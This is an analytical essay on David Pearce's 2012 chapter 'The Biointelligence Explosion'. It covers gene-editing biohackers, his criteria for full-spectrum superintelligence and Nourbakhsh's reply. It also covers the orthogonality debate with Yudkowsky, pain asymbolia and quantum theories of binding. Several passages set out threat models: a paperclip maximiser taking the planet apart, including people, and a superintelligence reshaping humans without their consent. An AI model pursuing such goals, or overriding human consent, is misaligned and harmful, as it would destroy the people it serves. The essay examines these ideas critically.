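# David Pearce's "The Biointelligence Explosion": sentient superintelligence and nonconscious digital AI

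## What the 2012 chapter claims

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, a 2012 book chapter, David Pearce argues that minds far more capable than ours will come from humans who edit their own genes with the help of computers. He thinks computers alone will not produce such minds because they have no experiences, and a mind without experiences cannot find out what pain is or why it matters.

Pearce is a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom. Its members want to use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology. He became known for an online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), in which he predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually rid the living world of pain and all other unpleasant experience. In the 2012 chapter, he combined that aim with a theory of superintelligence.

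The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues. A singularity here means a stretch of history in which technology accelerates so sharply that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. The editors set two versions side by side. The first begins with an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which a mind improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. That mind is usually assumed to be software. In the second version, people enhance themselves until their successors are no longer human in the present sense. The book's introduction, which Pearce co-wrote, calls this a "biointelligence explosion". The contributors to that part of the volume did not share a single view. Randal Koene, for example, argued for running human minds on other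 hardware, which Pearce's theory of consciousness would rule out.

Pearce uses "sentience" interchangeably with "consciousness" to mean the capacity to have experiences, including pleasure and pain. In ordinary philosophical usage, a zombie is an imaginary being that matches a person physically but experiences nothing. Pearce applies the word to any real machine that behaves intelligently but has no unified experience, and he holds that all digital computers are zombies. He is open to the idea that matter itself consists of minute flickers of experience, so he allows that a computer may contain some experience. But he denies that the flickers ever add up to a subject, somebody who experiences a world.

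Pearce's evidence is mostly the absence of progress toward digital sentience. He writes that ENIAC was not conscious in 1946 and that neither was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. A chart of "digital sentience" over those decades, he says, would show no progress. Nobody had, or has, an instrument for measuring digital sentience, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement, as Pearce partly concedes with the words "as far as we can tell".

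Pearce considers the pleasure-pain axis, the scale from agony to bliss on which experiences lie, to be a measure of value built into the world. In his view, anyone who thinks another creature's agony is unimportant has failed to grasp a fact about the world. He argues that a mind that grasped all such facts would be benevolent.

### The route

One way to make people more intelligent is through the germline, the genes that parents pass to their children. Pearce expects parents to start by screening embryos, then correct faulty genes, then add better ones, and eventually design the fertilised egg outright. He expects them to select for happiness as well as intelligence. Because each round has to wait for a generation to grow up, he estimates that the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" to accumulate, and he says this would not be a singularity.

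The explosion comes from editing the cells of people who are already alive. Pearce uses "biohacker" to mean someone who edits their own genes to change their abilities, moods and senses. The biohacker picks an edit, simulates the result with "narrow" AI (software built for a particular task), and repeatedly adjusts and simulates the edit until the prediction looks good. Then the biohacker makes the change. If it works, the biohacker is somewhat cleverer when designing the next edit, and has better software. Pearce expects people to begin with single genes, move on to clusters, and later this century edit hundreds of genes at once, along with the chemical switches that turn genes up and down in each region of the brain.

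Few people would need to read raw DNA to edit their genes. Most would use high-level editing programs, much as most people use a computer without knowing machine code. Pearce also imagines people growing new neurons from stem cells, enlarging their skulls to make room, and implanting chips in their brains. He prefers gene editing to drugs because a drug wears off and its benefits, if any, do not build up.

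That last point is important to the argument but doesn't establish that there would be an explosion, because edits that persist could accumulate at a steady rate. In an explosion, each gain has to shorten the wait for the next one, and Pearce doesn't estimate how much a given edit would improve a person's skill at designing edits, or how long an adult brain would take to respond. On the chapter's second page, he says that common single-letter differences in DNA explain only a small percentage of the variation in IQ scores. If so, the early rounds of the loop, which edit one gene at a time, would probably yield very little.

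### The mouse and the pain gene

Pearce works through one example, NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. This receptor is a molecule in brain cells that detects when two signals arrive together and so helps the brain form associations. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene, and these "Doogie mice", as they became known, learned better. Wang, Cui and colleagues, including Tsien, later bred rats with extra NR2B and improved their memory too (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

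Suppose a biohacker copies the genetic change that made the mice clever. Pearce notes that those mice were also more sensitive to pain, and the human might be too. So the biohacker makes a second edit, adding a "low pain" variant of SCN9A, a gene that affects how readily pain nerves fire. People with mutations that disable this gene feel no pain at all. The biohacker now has to balance two edits, and may need a third to correct the second. Pearce compares this to taking several drugs at once.

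Pearce's sketch leaves out biology that supports his point about complications but weakens his case for the remedy. According to *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the altered mice reacted to brief painful stimuli just as ordinary mice did, and reacted more strongly only after inflammation. The experimenters had raised NR2B in the forebrain, so the extra sensitivity arose there. SCN9A acts mainly in the nerve cells that bring pain signals in from the body, as *The non-synonymous SNP, R1150W, in SCN9A is not associated with chronic widespread pain* explains. A biohacker who turned down SCN9A to treat a side effect that appears mainly when tissue is inflamed would therefore dull the quick warning pains, which the first edit hadn't changed.

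It is also unclear which variant to add. One common variant of SCN9A, R1150W, is linked to pain scores, but it raises them. *Deciphering the Structural and Functional Effects of the R1150W Non-Synonymous Variant* puts its frequency at about 10%, so most people already carry the milder version. The 2012 study of chronic widespread pain found no association with R1150W in either direction. The remaining option is a mutation that abolishes pain altogether, which is a much more drastic change.

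This involves only two genes. Two hundred edits would make 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three, and the edits within any of these might interact. Pearce anticipates the "combinatorial explosion" and replies that the biohacker will have powerful software.

On Pearce's account, the software has to be very good because there will be little other evidence to rely on. Randomised trials would take decades because humans live so long, and well-controlled trials may be impossible because only identical twins share a genome. Ethics committees would refuse most proposals, but he expects biohackers to go ahead without approval. He also expects accidents and "personal tragedies". He defends such experiments by noting that every conception is already an uncontrolled genetic experiment, but admits that in so cruel a world the comparison "cuts both ways".

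### Why change human nature at all

Pearce wants people to edit their motives as well as their abilities. He argues that human nature, left as it is in an age of weapons of mass destruction, is the largest threat to sentient life, larger than a runaway AI. He considers drugs modelled on MDMA (ecstasy) and a permanent increase in oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust, but raises objections to both. People on oxytocin would be easy to exploit, for instance, and stronger bonds within a group can mean more hostility to outsiders.

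Pearce's bigger worry is how long a biological cure for aggression would take to spread. He expects most religious believers and traditionalists to decline to alter themselves or their children, so he foresees "centuries" of political compromise first. This is hard to reconcile with his other dates. If serious self-editing arrives later this century and friendliness takes several centuries more, the first people to enhance themselves repeatedly will have better memories but still be as competitive as ordinary humans.

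Most people drift back to a habitual level of mood after good and bad events. Pearce hopes to raise that level until even the low points are pleasant. This goal is often mistaken for uniform bliss, but moods would still rise and fall in response to what happens, because he accepts that a creature equally blissful about everything could not act intelligently.

### Six criteria

Pearce calls the goal "full-spectrum superintelligence", a mind that masters both the formal and the subjective properties of minds. He gives six criteria for it and describes the list as provisional and incomplete.

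1. It solves the binding problem, which is the question of how activity spread across the brain becomes one unified experience of whole objects, and so runs a live model of its surroundings.
2. It has a self, or something that does the same job, to which the intelligence belongs.
3. It can take the perspective of other minds, including what one person believes that another wants.
4. It can tell what is important from what is trivial.
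5. It can explore and reason about many kinds of consciousness, such as dreams, psychedelic states, or whatever a bat experiences when it navigates by echo.
6. It has formal intelligence, the rule-following, mathematical and verbal ability that IQ tests score.

Pearce calls the sixth kind of intelligence "autistic", a use of the diagnosis that many readers will find inaccurate and unkind; "formal" would convey his meaning. He writes that faster computers will clearly speed up formal intelligence, but that for the other five "the picture is murkier".

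Pearce's criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence include unified experience and the exploration of other states of consciousness, so a system without experience fails by definition, however well it performs. This makes the conclusion that digital AI can never be full-spectrum superintelligence less substantial than it sounds. The harder questions are whether computers lack unified experience and whether that lack would limit what they can do. Pearce answers yes to both. He says a zombie could not investigate experience at first hand and would be bad at predicting people, who often talk about and act on their feelings. For the same reason, he thinks a rogue AI would be vulnerable to human cunning. These are claims about behaviour, which later machines could confirm or refute. Pearce has some reason to accept that test, since he grants that "intelligence" commonly means the ability to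 achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

### Is biology supposed to be faster?

Pearce writes that software is faster than biology, with one exception. Genetic change in humans "has always been slow", while programs run exponentially faster, copy without limit, and are easy to edit and debug. The exception is building a unified picture of the surroundings in real time, where he calls organic minds "ultrafast" and classical computers slow. He compares AlphaDog, a four-legged robot of the day, unfavourably with a bumblebee. The exception depends on a quantum account of binding that he describes as outside the mainstream.

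Pearce argues against replacement on the grounds that digital AI cannot meet the criteria that involve experience, and that people will absorb it. His case depends little on which is faster. He accepts that "narrow-spectrum" digital superintelligence could run on chips inside the body, supplying formal knowledge on demand to a conscious brain. He writes that the fate of biological humanity is more likely to be "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple ...".

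Pearce is also less certain than his tone suggests. He says the argument for the primacy of biological minds "isn't decisive", partly because people can program or train machines for their own manipulative purposes. He thinks it is "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether robots will ever match human world-modelling and mind-reading in most open settings. He does not dispute that a computer with infinite time and memory could formally simulate any process that can take digital form. But his agnosticism is limited to what machines may be able to do, and he firmly predicts that classical digital computers will never be conscious except in a trivial sense.

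### Nourbakhsh's reply

The editors printed a short response by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh straight after the chapter. Nourbakhsh thinks that Pearce and the prophets of AI both wrongly put their faith in a sudden break with everything engineers have achieved so far. He is just as critical of the AI side, and attributes its best recent achievement, Watson's quiz victory, partly to Watson's speed on the buzzer.

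Nourbakhsh's main objection is to the simulator. A biohacker needs evidence that an edit will produce a better self and not "a buggier you". The software could provide that evidence only by running an entire altered human being in a realistic world, because anything less faithful than reality will miss side effects. He calls such a simulator the Everything Engine and argues that steady growth in computing speed will not produce one.

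Testing will not catch every fault either. As a system becomes more complex, the number of states it can be in grows beyond what any programme of tests can cover. Nourbakhsh's example is the Toyota Prius, which is vastly simpler than a human body. Its brakes failed on a few occasions because of a rare combination of vibration, hardware and firmware, although engineers had worked specifically to make sure that brakes never fail.

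The faults also accumulate. In the 1980s, he recalls, roboticists tried to build intelligence in layers, testing each simple behaviour and fixing it in place before adding the next. The second layer disrupted the first. By the fourth, repairing side effects took more work than the original engineering, and the money ran out. He expects that after a few major revisions, biohackers would likewise spend their time undoing the consequences of earlier changes. He adds that they would depend on the companies that sold the tools, which is a fair criticism of Pearce's picture of free individuals with open-source genes.

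Pearce anticipated part of this criticism. His NR2B example involves side effects and patches, he says that most of the risks are presumably still unknown, and he advises leaving alone the basic genes that evolution has hardly changed. He also offers an answer to Nourbakhsh's closing complaint that permanent happiness would turn into drudgery, since moods would still vary under his scheme. But he does not address how accurate the simulator must be. He treats software as the solution to complexity, while Nourbakhsh argues that the software would first have to represent that complexity.

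The objection is stronger than Nourbakhsh made it, because Pearce's own theory supports it. Pearce describes imitating even the simplest sentient animal on a classical computer as "daunting", and holds that if minds are quantum-mechanical by nature, digital copies of them are impossible. Yet the edits that interest him change moods, senses and states of consciousness. A classical computer might predict what an edit does to a protein or a nerve cell, but if Pearce is right about consciousness, it could not show what living with the edit would feel like. The biohacker would have to try it to find out. Pearce suggests that quantum computers may eventually run the tests, but his proposal would then depend on a second undeveloped technology.

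### The printed text and the online one

Pearce's online text of *The Biointelligence Explosion* is dated 2012, with a note that he last updated it in 2016, and the changes matter to anyone checking his forecasts. He added two sentences on CRISPR, the gene-editing method that spread through laboratories after the book came out, and called it a "gamechanger". But he left in his original complaint, a few paragraphs later, that even crude gene editing requires laborious techniques. He also added a line proposing an experimental test of his quantum account of binding and a bibliography entry for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

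Pearce returned to the theme in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) and in a set of slides called *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, where he counts large language models such as ChatGPT among the zombies. His website, HedWeb, also hosts a log in which the AI model Claude drafts a "2026 edition" of the essay at a user's request. Because these versions came later, any claim about what Pearce foresaw in 2012 has to rest on the printed chapter, which does not mention CRISPR.

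## Would a mind that understood suffering have to care about it?

Pearce believes that a mind which fully understood suffering would try to end it. Many people who worry about AI think such a mind could still pursue something else. They call this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

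Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in "The Superintelligent Will", published the same year as Pearce's chapter. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version in 2013. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power to run. He then argues that if people can build an AI as capable as a human, they can build one with any of an enormous range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they might go on to build.

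There are some obvious exceptions. A very small mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But these exceptions don't rule out the standard illustration, the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the planet apart for materials, including people, without ill will towards anyone.

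Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, tries to show that such a mind is possible by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out which plans lead to a lot of paperclips. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without being paid.

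*General purpose intelligence*, an online essay defending the thesis, likens it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. The essay uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean something like efficiency, or skill at solving problems with limited knowledge and resources. Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence must also have experiences, so the two sides are often talking about different things.

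In the 2012 chapter's one sentence on paperclips, Pearce writes that an AI bent on maximising them would be "recognisably autistic rather than incomprehensibly alien". He means that it would have formal intelligence and little else. He also discusses the orthogonality thesis, though not by name. He grants that benevolence and intelligence look "orthogonal" at first, and that there is nothing obviously incoherent about a malevolent God, then tries to show that this impression is mistaken.

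### Pearce's argument, step by step

Pearce does not number his premises, and he spreads them over some twenty pages. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Experiences are objective facts. Somebody's agony happens at a particular place and time, and is as much a part of nature as the mass of an electron.
2. A superintelligence must represent such facts adequately. A mind that could learn nothing about a basic feature of the world would not deserve the name.
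3. To represent agony adequately is to grasp that it ought not to be.
4. An impartial mind gives every perspective its due weight, because nothing in nature singles out one creature's perspective as the one that counts.
5. So a full-spectrum superintelligence will act to relieve suffering wherever it can.

A defender of orthogonality can accept the first premise. The third is unusual. Philosophers since Hume have doubted that anyone can derive what ought to be the case from what is the case, but Pearce thinks that pain avoids this problem. A person whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without deriving anything, because "I ought not to be in this state" is part of how the burn feels. He doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony, but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense.

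Pearce does not extend any of this to zombies. Someone could program a zombie to turn all matter within reach into "utilitronium", matter arranged to contain as much bliss as possible, or into its opposite, "dolorium". It would do either without any insight into what it was doing. He calls this "at least a notional risk" and warns elsewhere against underestimating zombies.

Pearce in effect concedes the orthogonality thesis for every machine he thinks anyone can build with classical digital computers. It remains disputed whether the thesis also holds for sentient minds, and whether a mind without sentience should count as superintelligent. The second question is partly about words. A zombie that could out-plan every human institution would be just as dangerous if we called it stupid. Pearce's only argument against this danger is his prediction that zombies will be bad at understanding people.

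### Knowing about pain and being in pain

The second and third premises depend on the word "represent", which can mean two things. A cardiologist can represent a heart attack in great detail without having one. If a superintelligence represents agony in that way, it may know what causes the agony, how long it will last and what the victim would give to stop it, but the third premise does not follow. If representing agony means undergoing it, the third premise is much more plausible, but someone then has to show that a superintelligence must undergo agony.

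Pearce argues that a mind that understood suffering would have to care about it. He imagines a tribe of brilliant reasoners, all blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that produces visual experience and becomes convinced that such experience matters enormously. He is right, but he cannot persuade the others because they lack the concepts. Pearce thinks the same is true of pain, and that anyone who doubts its importance is not feeling it.

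Even if Pearce is right that some knowledge comes only with experience, that knowledge need not govern what a person does afterwards. Many people who have been in severe pain later inflict it on others. So Pearce needs the superintelligence to feel other creatures' pain while it is deciding what to do. He does describe it as doing this, through a perfected form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch that they see on someone else.

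But a superintelligence that shared everyone's pain could end its own share by cutting the connection, which would be easier than relieving the whole world's suffering. A person who pulls a hand out of a fire is likewise acting to end their own pain. Pearce could reply that the mind would then be ignorant of others' pain, and so no longer a full-spectrum superintelligence. That's true by his definition, but the definition gives the mind no reason to remain one.

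Pain asymbolia challenges the third premise more directly. People with this rare condition, which usually results from brain damage that involves a region called the insula, report that they feel pain but do not mind it. They may make no effort to pull away from a pinprick, and some smile or laugh. They come close to asserting the sentence that Pearce thinks makes no sense.

How much this weakens Pearce's argument depends on what asymbolics have lost. The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that ordinary pain has separable parts, and that asymbolics keep the sensation but lose its unpleasantness. Pearce can accept this and reply that the unpleasantness is what matters and that asymbolics aren't in agony. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about what happens to their bodies, and that we can therefore learn little about pain itself from their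 indifference. If Klein is right, the urge to stop pain depends partly on the person who has it, so a different kind of mind might have the pain without the urge, which the third premise rules out.

Pearce himself has described a similar split between pleasure and desire. In a public argument with Yudkowsky in 2013, he noted that drugs can produce bliss without desire by stimulating the brain's opioid system while the dopamine system isn't functioning, and that the reverse intervention can produce desire without pleasure. He meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's account of happiness as a kind of motivation, but it also counts against Pearce's own account. If bliss can leave a person with no wish to do anything, then feeling something good doesn't by itself compel anyone to pursue it.

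### Other people's pain

Even if my agony gives me a reason to stop it, the fourth premise still has to get from there to a reason for me to stop yours. Pearce acknowledges this gap and calls it the fallacy of composition. Each individual may seek happiness, but it doesn't follow that each seeks happiness for everyone. His example is Genghis Khan, who was not trying to spread universal bliss.

Pearce uses impartiality to connect understanding suffering with caring about it. He argues that each of us seems to be at the centre of the world, but that this is an illusion favoured by natural selection, and a mind that understood all perspectives at once would be free of it. But "giving weight" to a perspective can mean estimating how strong a feeling is or letting the feeling count when deciding what to do. A selfish person can estimate correctly without believing he is the centre of the world.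 He may know that his neighbour's toothache is worse than his own and still spend his money on his own dentist.

Pearce himself raises the obvious counterexample, sociopaths. Some do well on IQ tests, and they know that their victims suffer but don't care. He answers that a mind can represent another's experience more or less well, and that sociopaths do it poorly. He adds that ordinary people share the defect, and that by the standards of later minds "perhaps we're all ignorant quasi-sociopaths". In 2013 he gave the same explanation for a man who had enjoyed burning ants with a magnifying glass, saying that the man's enjoyment distorted his idea of what the ants were going through.

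This may be true of the man and the ants. As a general answer it may be circular, because Pearce treats indifference to suffering as proof that somebody has failed to understand it. He would need a test of understanding that doesn't depend on caring, and the natural one is prediction. A con artist or an interrogator may be very good at predicting what frightened people will do, and use that skill to hurt them. If such a person passes every test of understanding except caring, then understanding suffering doesn't require caring about it.

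Pearce's argument for friendliness also applies only to the ideal end point, a finished full-spectrum superintelligence, and not to the partly improved people who come before it. He accepts that early mirror-touch synaesthetes could still do evil, because their other mental limitations would keep them from acting rationally for everyone's good.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

The 2013 argument took place in the comments under an online guide to decision theory, the study of how to make good choices. In the guide's example, Jane is in an unfamiliar restaurant and has to choose between a hamburger, which any cook can make, and monkfish, which is wonderful if the chef is good and terrible otherwise. Pearce, who later explained that his "vegan blood pressure" had risen, objected that Jane would be irrational to choose the burger, whatever the chef was like, because she would be ignoring a cow's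 much stronger preference not to be harmed.

Yudkowsky replied that Jane had made no mistake. She doesn't falsely believe that she is special. She models the world accurately and picks the plan that gets her the most burgers. Somebody with kinder goals could use the same model to pick a different plan.

Suppose two machines share a perfect model of the world and have to choose between two plans. Plan A yields 1,000 paperclips and an hour of agony for a cow, and plan B yields 999 paperclips and no agony. The first machine scores outcomes by paperclips alone, so it picks plan A. The second also deducts 500 points for the agony, so it picks plan B. Each machine picks the action *a* that maximizes the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all possible outcomes *o*, where P is the predicted probability of each outcome given the action and U is the scoring rule. The machines have the same P but different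 U, and nothing they could learn about the cow would give the first machine a reason, by its own scoring, to change its rule.

Pearce agreed that nonconscious machines of this kind were possible, but he had thought Yudkowsky was describing a machine that also knew first-hand what experience was like. If a paperclip maximiser stumbled on consciousness, he said, it would have discovered something momentous about nature. He could not see how it would keep its goals after that, because intelligent minds revise their assumptions when the evidence surprises them.

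Yudkowsky answered that the machine would not be surprised, since it could already predict everything that happiness makes people do, including writing papers about how mysterious happiness is. It could do this without being happy or sympathetic. It would also judge any proposed change to its goals by how many paperclips the change would produce. Its victims' misery is "not a future paperclip," in Yudkowsky's words, so knowing about it would give the machine no reason to change its goals.

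Yudkowsky also had a theory about why Pearce found it hard to believe that a mind could understand happiness without wanting it. In a human brain, understanding what happiness is like and wanting it go together. Pearce uses his own brain to imagine another mind understanding happiness, so he imagines that mind wanting it too. Yudkowsky said he had held much the same view in 1996 and abandoned it in 2003. He added that if understanding a motive required sharing it, Pearce couldn't understand a paperclip maximiser without wanting to make paperclips himself.

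Pearce took this seriously enough to imagine a felt quality of "clippiness", as compelling to some mind as bliss is to us. If it existed, he said, humans would be ignorant of it, and the remedy would be to add the missing faculty to our brains. But he doubted that it existed. His best guess was that nature has only one scale of value, though he admitted that he was floundering. He also conceded that if a shortage of paperclips caused a machine anguish far beyond anything a human can feel, the machine would be entitled to put its own anguish first. This follows from his view that the amount of suffering matters, whatever the suffering is about. It also means that even a perfectly impartial mind might make paperclips to relieve that anguish.

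Other participants raised the harder case of a machine that, to predict a person in pain accurately, might have to run a simulation so detailed that the simulation itself suffered. The machine would then contain the experience that Pearce says it lacks, but its behavior would not change unless the suffering part had some control over its actions. Pearce would deny that a digital simulation can suffer. For a biological mind, he must also assume that a unified subject cannot keep a feeling from affecting its decisions, and pain asymbolia gives some reason to doubt this.

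Yudkowsky's argument about what a capable agent must do was stronger than Pearce's. But he did not show that a machine without experience would know everything there is to know, because he counted as knowledge only what helps an agent to predict and act. Pearce could accept the whole description of the paperclip maximiser and still say that the machine does not know what pain is like. That ignorance would make a practical difference only if machines without experience also turned out to be poor at predicting people.

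### Later arguments

More recently, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have challenged the thesis on other grounds. They argue that the usual case for an AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Expecting machines to overtake us in general requires assuming they have general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question one's own goals. A machine with that kind of intelligence might question whether paperclips were worth making, so expecting it to keep making them requires treating intelligence as only skill at finding means.

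A paperclip maximizer might ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, but it would need a standard for answering, and its only standard may be the number of paperclips. It could be excellent at moral philosophy and use that skill only to predict what philosophers will do. It also wouldn't need general intelligence in the richer sense to be dangerous, since turning people into paperclips requires only skill at finding means to a goal.

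Moral realists, who think that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, have a different argument. A machine able to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics. Mathematical facts are not physical objects, so if the machine can discover them by reasoning, it could presumably discover moral facts the same way. This may well be right, and if so the machine would know when it was doing wrong. But people often do things they know are wrong, as many burglars do. To conclude that the machine would behave well, the realist has to add that moral knowledge always motivates, and strongly enough to override every other goal.

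Carissa Véliz (2021) comes closest to Pearce. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it, and that algorithms, which feel nothing, cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. If she is right, sentience is necessary for moral understanding. But Pearce needs sentience to be sufficient for benevolence, at least when the understanding is complete, and her argument doesn't establish that. For present-day software, her argument supports those who worry about paperclip maximizers, because a system that cannot value anything has no conscience to restrain it.

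A weaker version of Pearce's claim might still be true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay, objects that a well-known defence of orthogonality attacks only an extreme rival, the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would share one of a few goals. A person can reject orthogonality without holding that view. In 2013 Pearce suggested separating biological minds, which have pleasure and pain, from hypothetical paperclip maximisers, and argued that biological minds would tend to become more compassionate as they became more rational. He said only that he was not convinced anyone knew enough to rule this out. Such a tendency is compatible with everything Yudkowsky said about machines, and it would be a reason for hope about enhanced humans, though not a guarantee.

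### What a benevolent superintelligence might do to people

Even if the argument worked, the superintelligence it describes would not be friendly to humans in particular. Pearce likens asking for "human-friendliness" to asking for "Aryan-friendliness", and he finds it unclear how a benevolent mind could want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to remain on Earth. Such a mind could not wantonly hurt anyone, by neglect or design, but he writes that it might "optimise your matter and energy into a blissful smart angel". He does not discuss whether the angel would still be you, or whether you would have to agree to the change.

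A mind that understood suffering might go further than caring about it. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, which seems to commit them to turning everything within reach into utilitronium, or uniformly blissful matter. Such matter could not think, so Pearce concludes that on this view the most valuable outcome "entails the extinction of intelligent life".

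Pearce does not say this would happen. He notes that even a classical utilitarian would have to decide how to trade the amount of bliss against its intensity, and he calls the best arrangement of matter an open question. He hopes for a gentler future in which people have raised moods and keep as many of their present preferences as they like, which he thinks almost any ethical theory could accept. Humans might choose this future for themselves, but the argument that understanding suffering leads to benevolence does not single it out. A mind that weighed all suffering impartially might see no reason to wait for human consent.

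Elsewhere in the chapter, Pearce warns that this kind of compassion can be dangerous in humans. He thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and gives the example of negative utilitarians with expertise in bioweapons or AI, since negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering. He proposes to remove the danger by changing human nature, partly by making people far more compassionate, but he does not explain why these more compassionate people would reject wiping out humanity as a way to prevent suffering.

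## What experiments on brains and people show

Pearce's claim that digital computers can never be conscious depends on the binding problem, which appears in the first of his six criteria. The problem is to explain how the brain combines separately processed features into one perception. When a red ball rolls across a table, some neurons respond to its colour, others to its outline and others to its movement. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where these responses are combined, yet a person watching sees one red, round, moving ball.

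People use the phrase for two different questions. One is how the brain assigns redness to the ball and not the table, so that someone can reach for the right thing. The other is why anyone experiences the ball, the table and the room together, as one scene. An engineer could answer the first question without addressing the second, since a camera system can store "red" and "round" under the same position on a grid. Pearce cares mostly about unified experience, but much of his evidence concerns how the brain keeps an object's features together.

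That evidence includes two rare conditions. People with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, cannot see movement. The best-known patient, whom Josef Zihl and colleagues described in 1983, had trouble pouring tea because the stream looked frozen and she couldn't see the cup filling. Cars that seemed far away were suddenly close. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, usually because of damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Anne Treisman and her colleagues studied a man with such damage who could look at two coloured letters for ten seconds and still report one letter in the other's colour.

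Pearce is right that such losses are crippling, and the man who swapped colours is a clear case of failed binding. Motion blindness is a weaker example, because there's no sign that Zihl's patient, who could no longer see movement, failed to bind the features she could still see. Both conditions also leave a single person who experiences a poorer world, so we learn little from them about why there is a single person at all.

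### From separate neurons to one subject

Pearce assumes that everything in nature follows from physics, so nothing wholly new can appear when parts combine. Even if each neuron had a little experience of its own, he argues, those experiences would not add up to a person's mind, just as the separate minds of 1.3 billion Chinese people would not become one mind by communicating. But a waking person experiences a whole scene at once. Pearce concludes that neurons cannot be as separate as they look under a microscope, and he thinks that only quantum coherence could unite them.

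In quantum physics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of states that we normally treat as alternatives, such as being here and being there. The combination is coherent as long as its components can still interfere with each other, as overlapping waves do. Pearce conjectures that when someone sees a ball, the neurons for its colour, shape and movement briefly form one coherent state, and that this state is the experience of the ball. A classical computer has no comparable state, because each of its bits is definitely either 0 or 1. In an interview with Magnus Vinding (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, Pearce said that even if every bit were replaced with a "pixel" of experience, a computer running the same program would still be a zombie.

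This argument works by elimination, so it depends on having considered every alternative. Vinding asked why electromagnetic fields in a synchronous state couldn't be the explanation instead. Pearce replied by discussing an incoherent light source, whose fields vary at random, rather than the synchronous fields Vinding had asked about. Pearce also accepts that if wholly new properties can emerge from complicated systems, digital minds might emerge too. He rejects such emergence because it would make nature lawless, and he calls his own solution "only a conjecture, not an affirmation of belief".

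It is also unclear why a superposition would bind features together. To see a red ball, a person needs the neurons for red and the neurons for round to be active together, which ordinary neurons can do. A superposition of firing and not firing instead combines alternative states. To get from that to two features in one experience, Pearce needs a further principle that physics does not supply.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have a better-known quantum theory of consciousness than Pearce's. They propose that gravity collapses quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Penrose wanted to explain how mathematicians grasp truths that, he argues, no computer program could reach. Pearce thinks this is the wrong ability to explain, because natural selection can hardly have favoured a talent for advanced mathematics.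 He wants to explain an animal's much older ability to see its surroundings as a whole. His superpositions involve whole neurons, and he proposes no new physics and no collapse.

### How long could coherence last?

Most physicists object that the brain is too warm and wet. Every molecule that bounces off an object carries away information about where the object is. Interference between the object's possible positions then disappears for all practical purposes, a process physicists call decoherence.

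In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly decoherence would destroy a neuron's superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. In the superposition, each of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a neighbouring ion or water molecule would reveal an ion's position and end the superposition. One ion on its own would stay coherent for roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, but because disturbing any of the million ions can destroy the whole state, the neuron's superposition would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Distant ions alone would destroy it in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. By comparison, thought and speech take a hundredth of a second or more.

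Tegmark also calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, and Pearce's chapter cites this figure for brain states in general. But Pearce's theory is about neurons, for which Tegmark's times are a million to ten million times shorter.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński disputed Tegmark's microtubule estimate, objecting that he had analysed a model nobody held. He had assumed that the superposed positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule, whereas the Penrose–Hameroff theory needs a separation only about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that coherence would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might extend this to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. They also objected that in Tegmark's formula coherence lasts longer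 as the temperature rises, the reverse of what experimenters see. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper, replied that this criticism mistakes which temperature range applies.

None of this helps Pearce, because Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, a later online paper, Pearce instead accepts that Tegmark's numbers may be about right and says that each unified state could be that brief. The brain would then run through anywhere from 10¹³ to more than 10²⁰ "frames" a second, and we would not notice the gaps, just as we don't notice the separate frames of a film. Perception lags events by about a tenth of a second, but he sees no conflict, since signals from the eyes only have to select which frames the brain produces.

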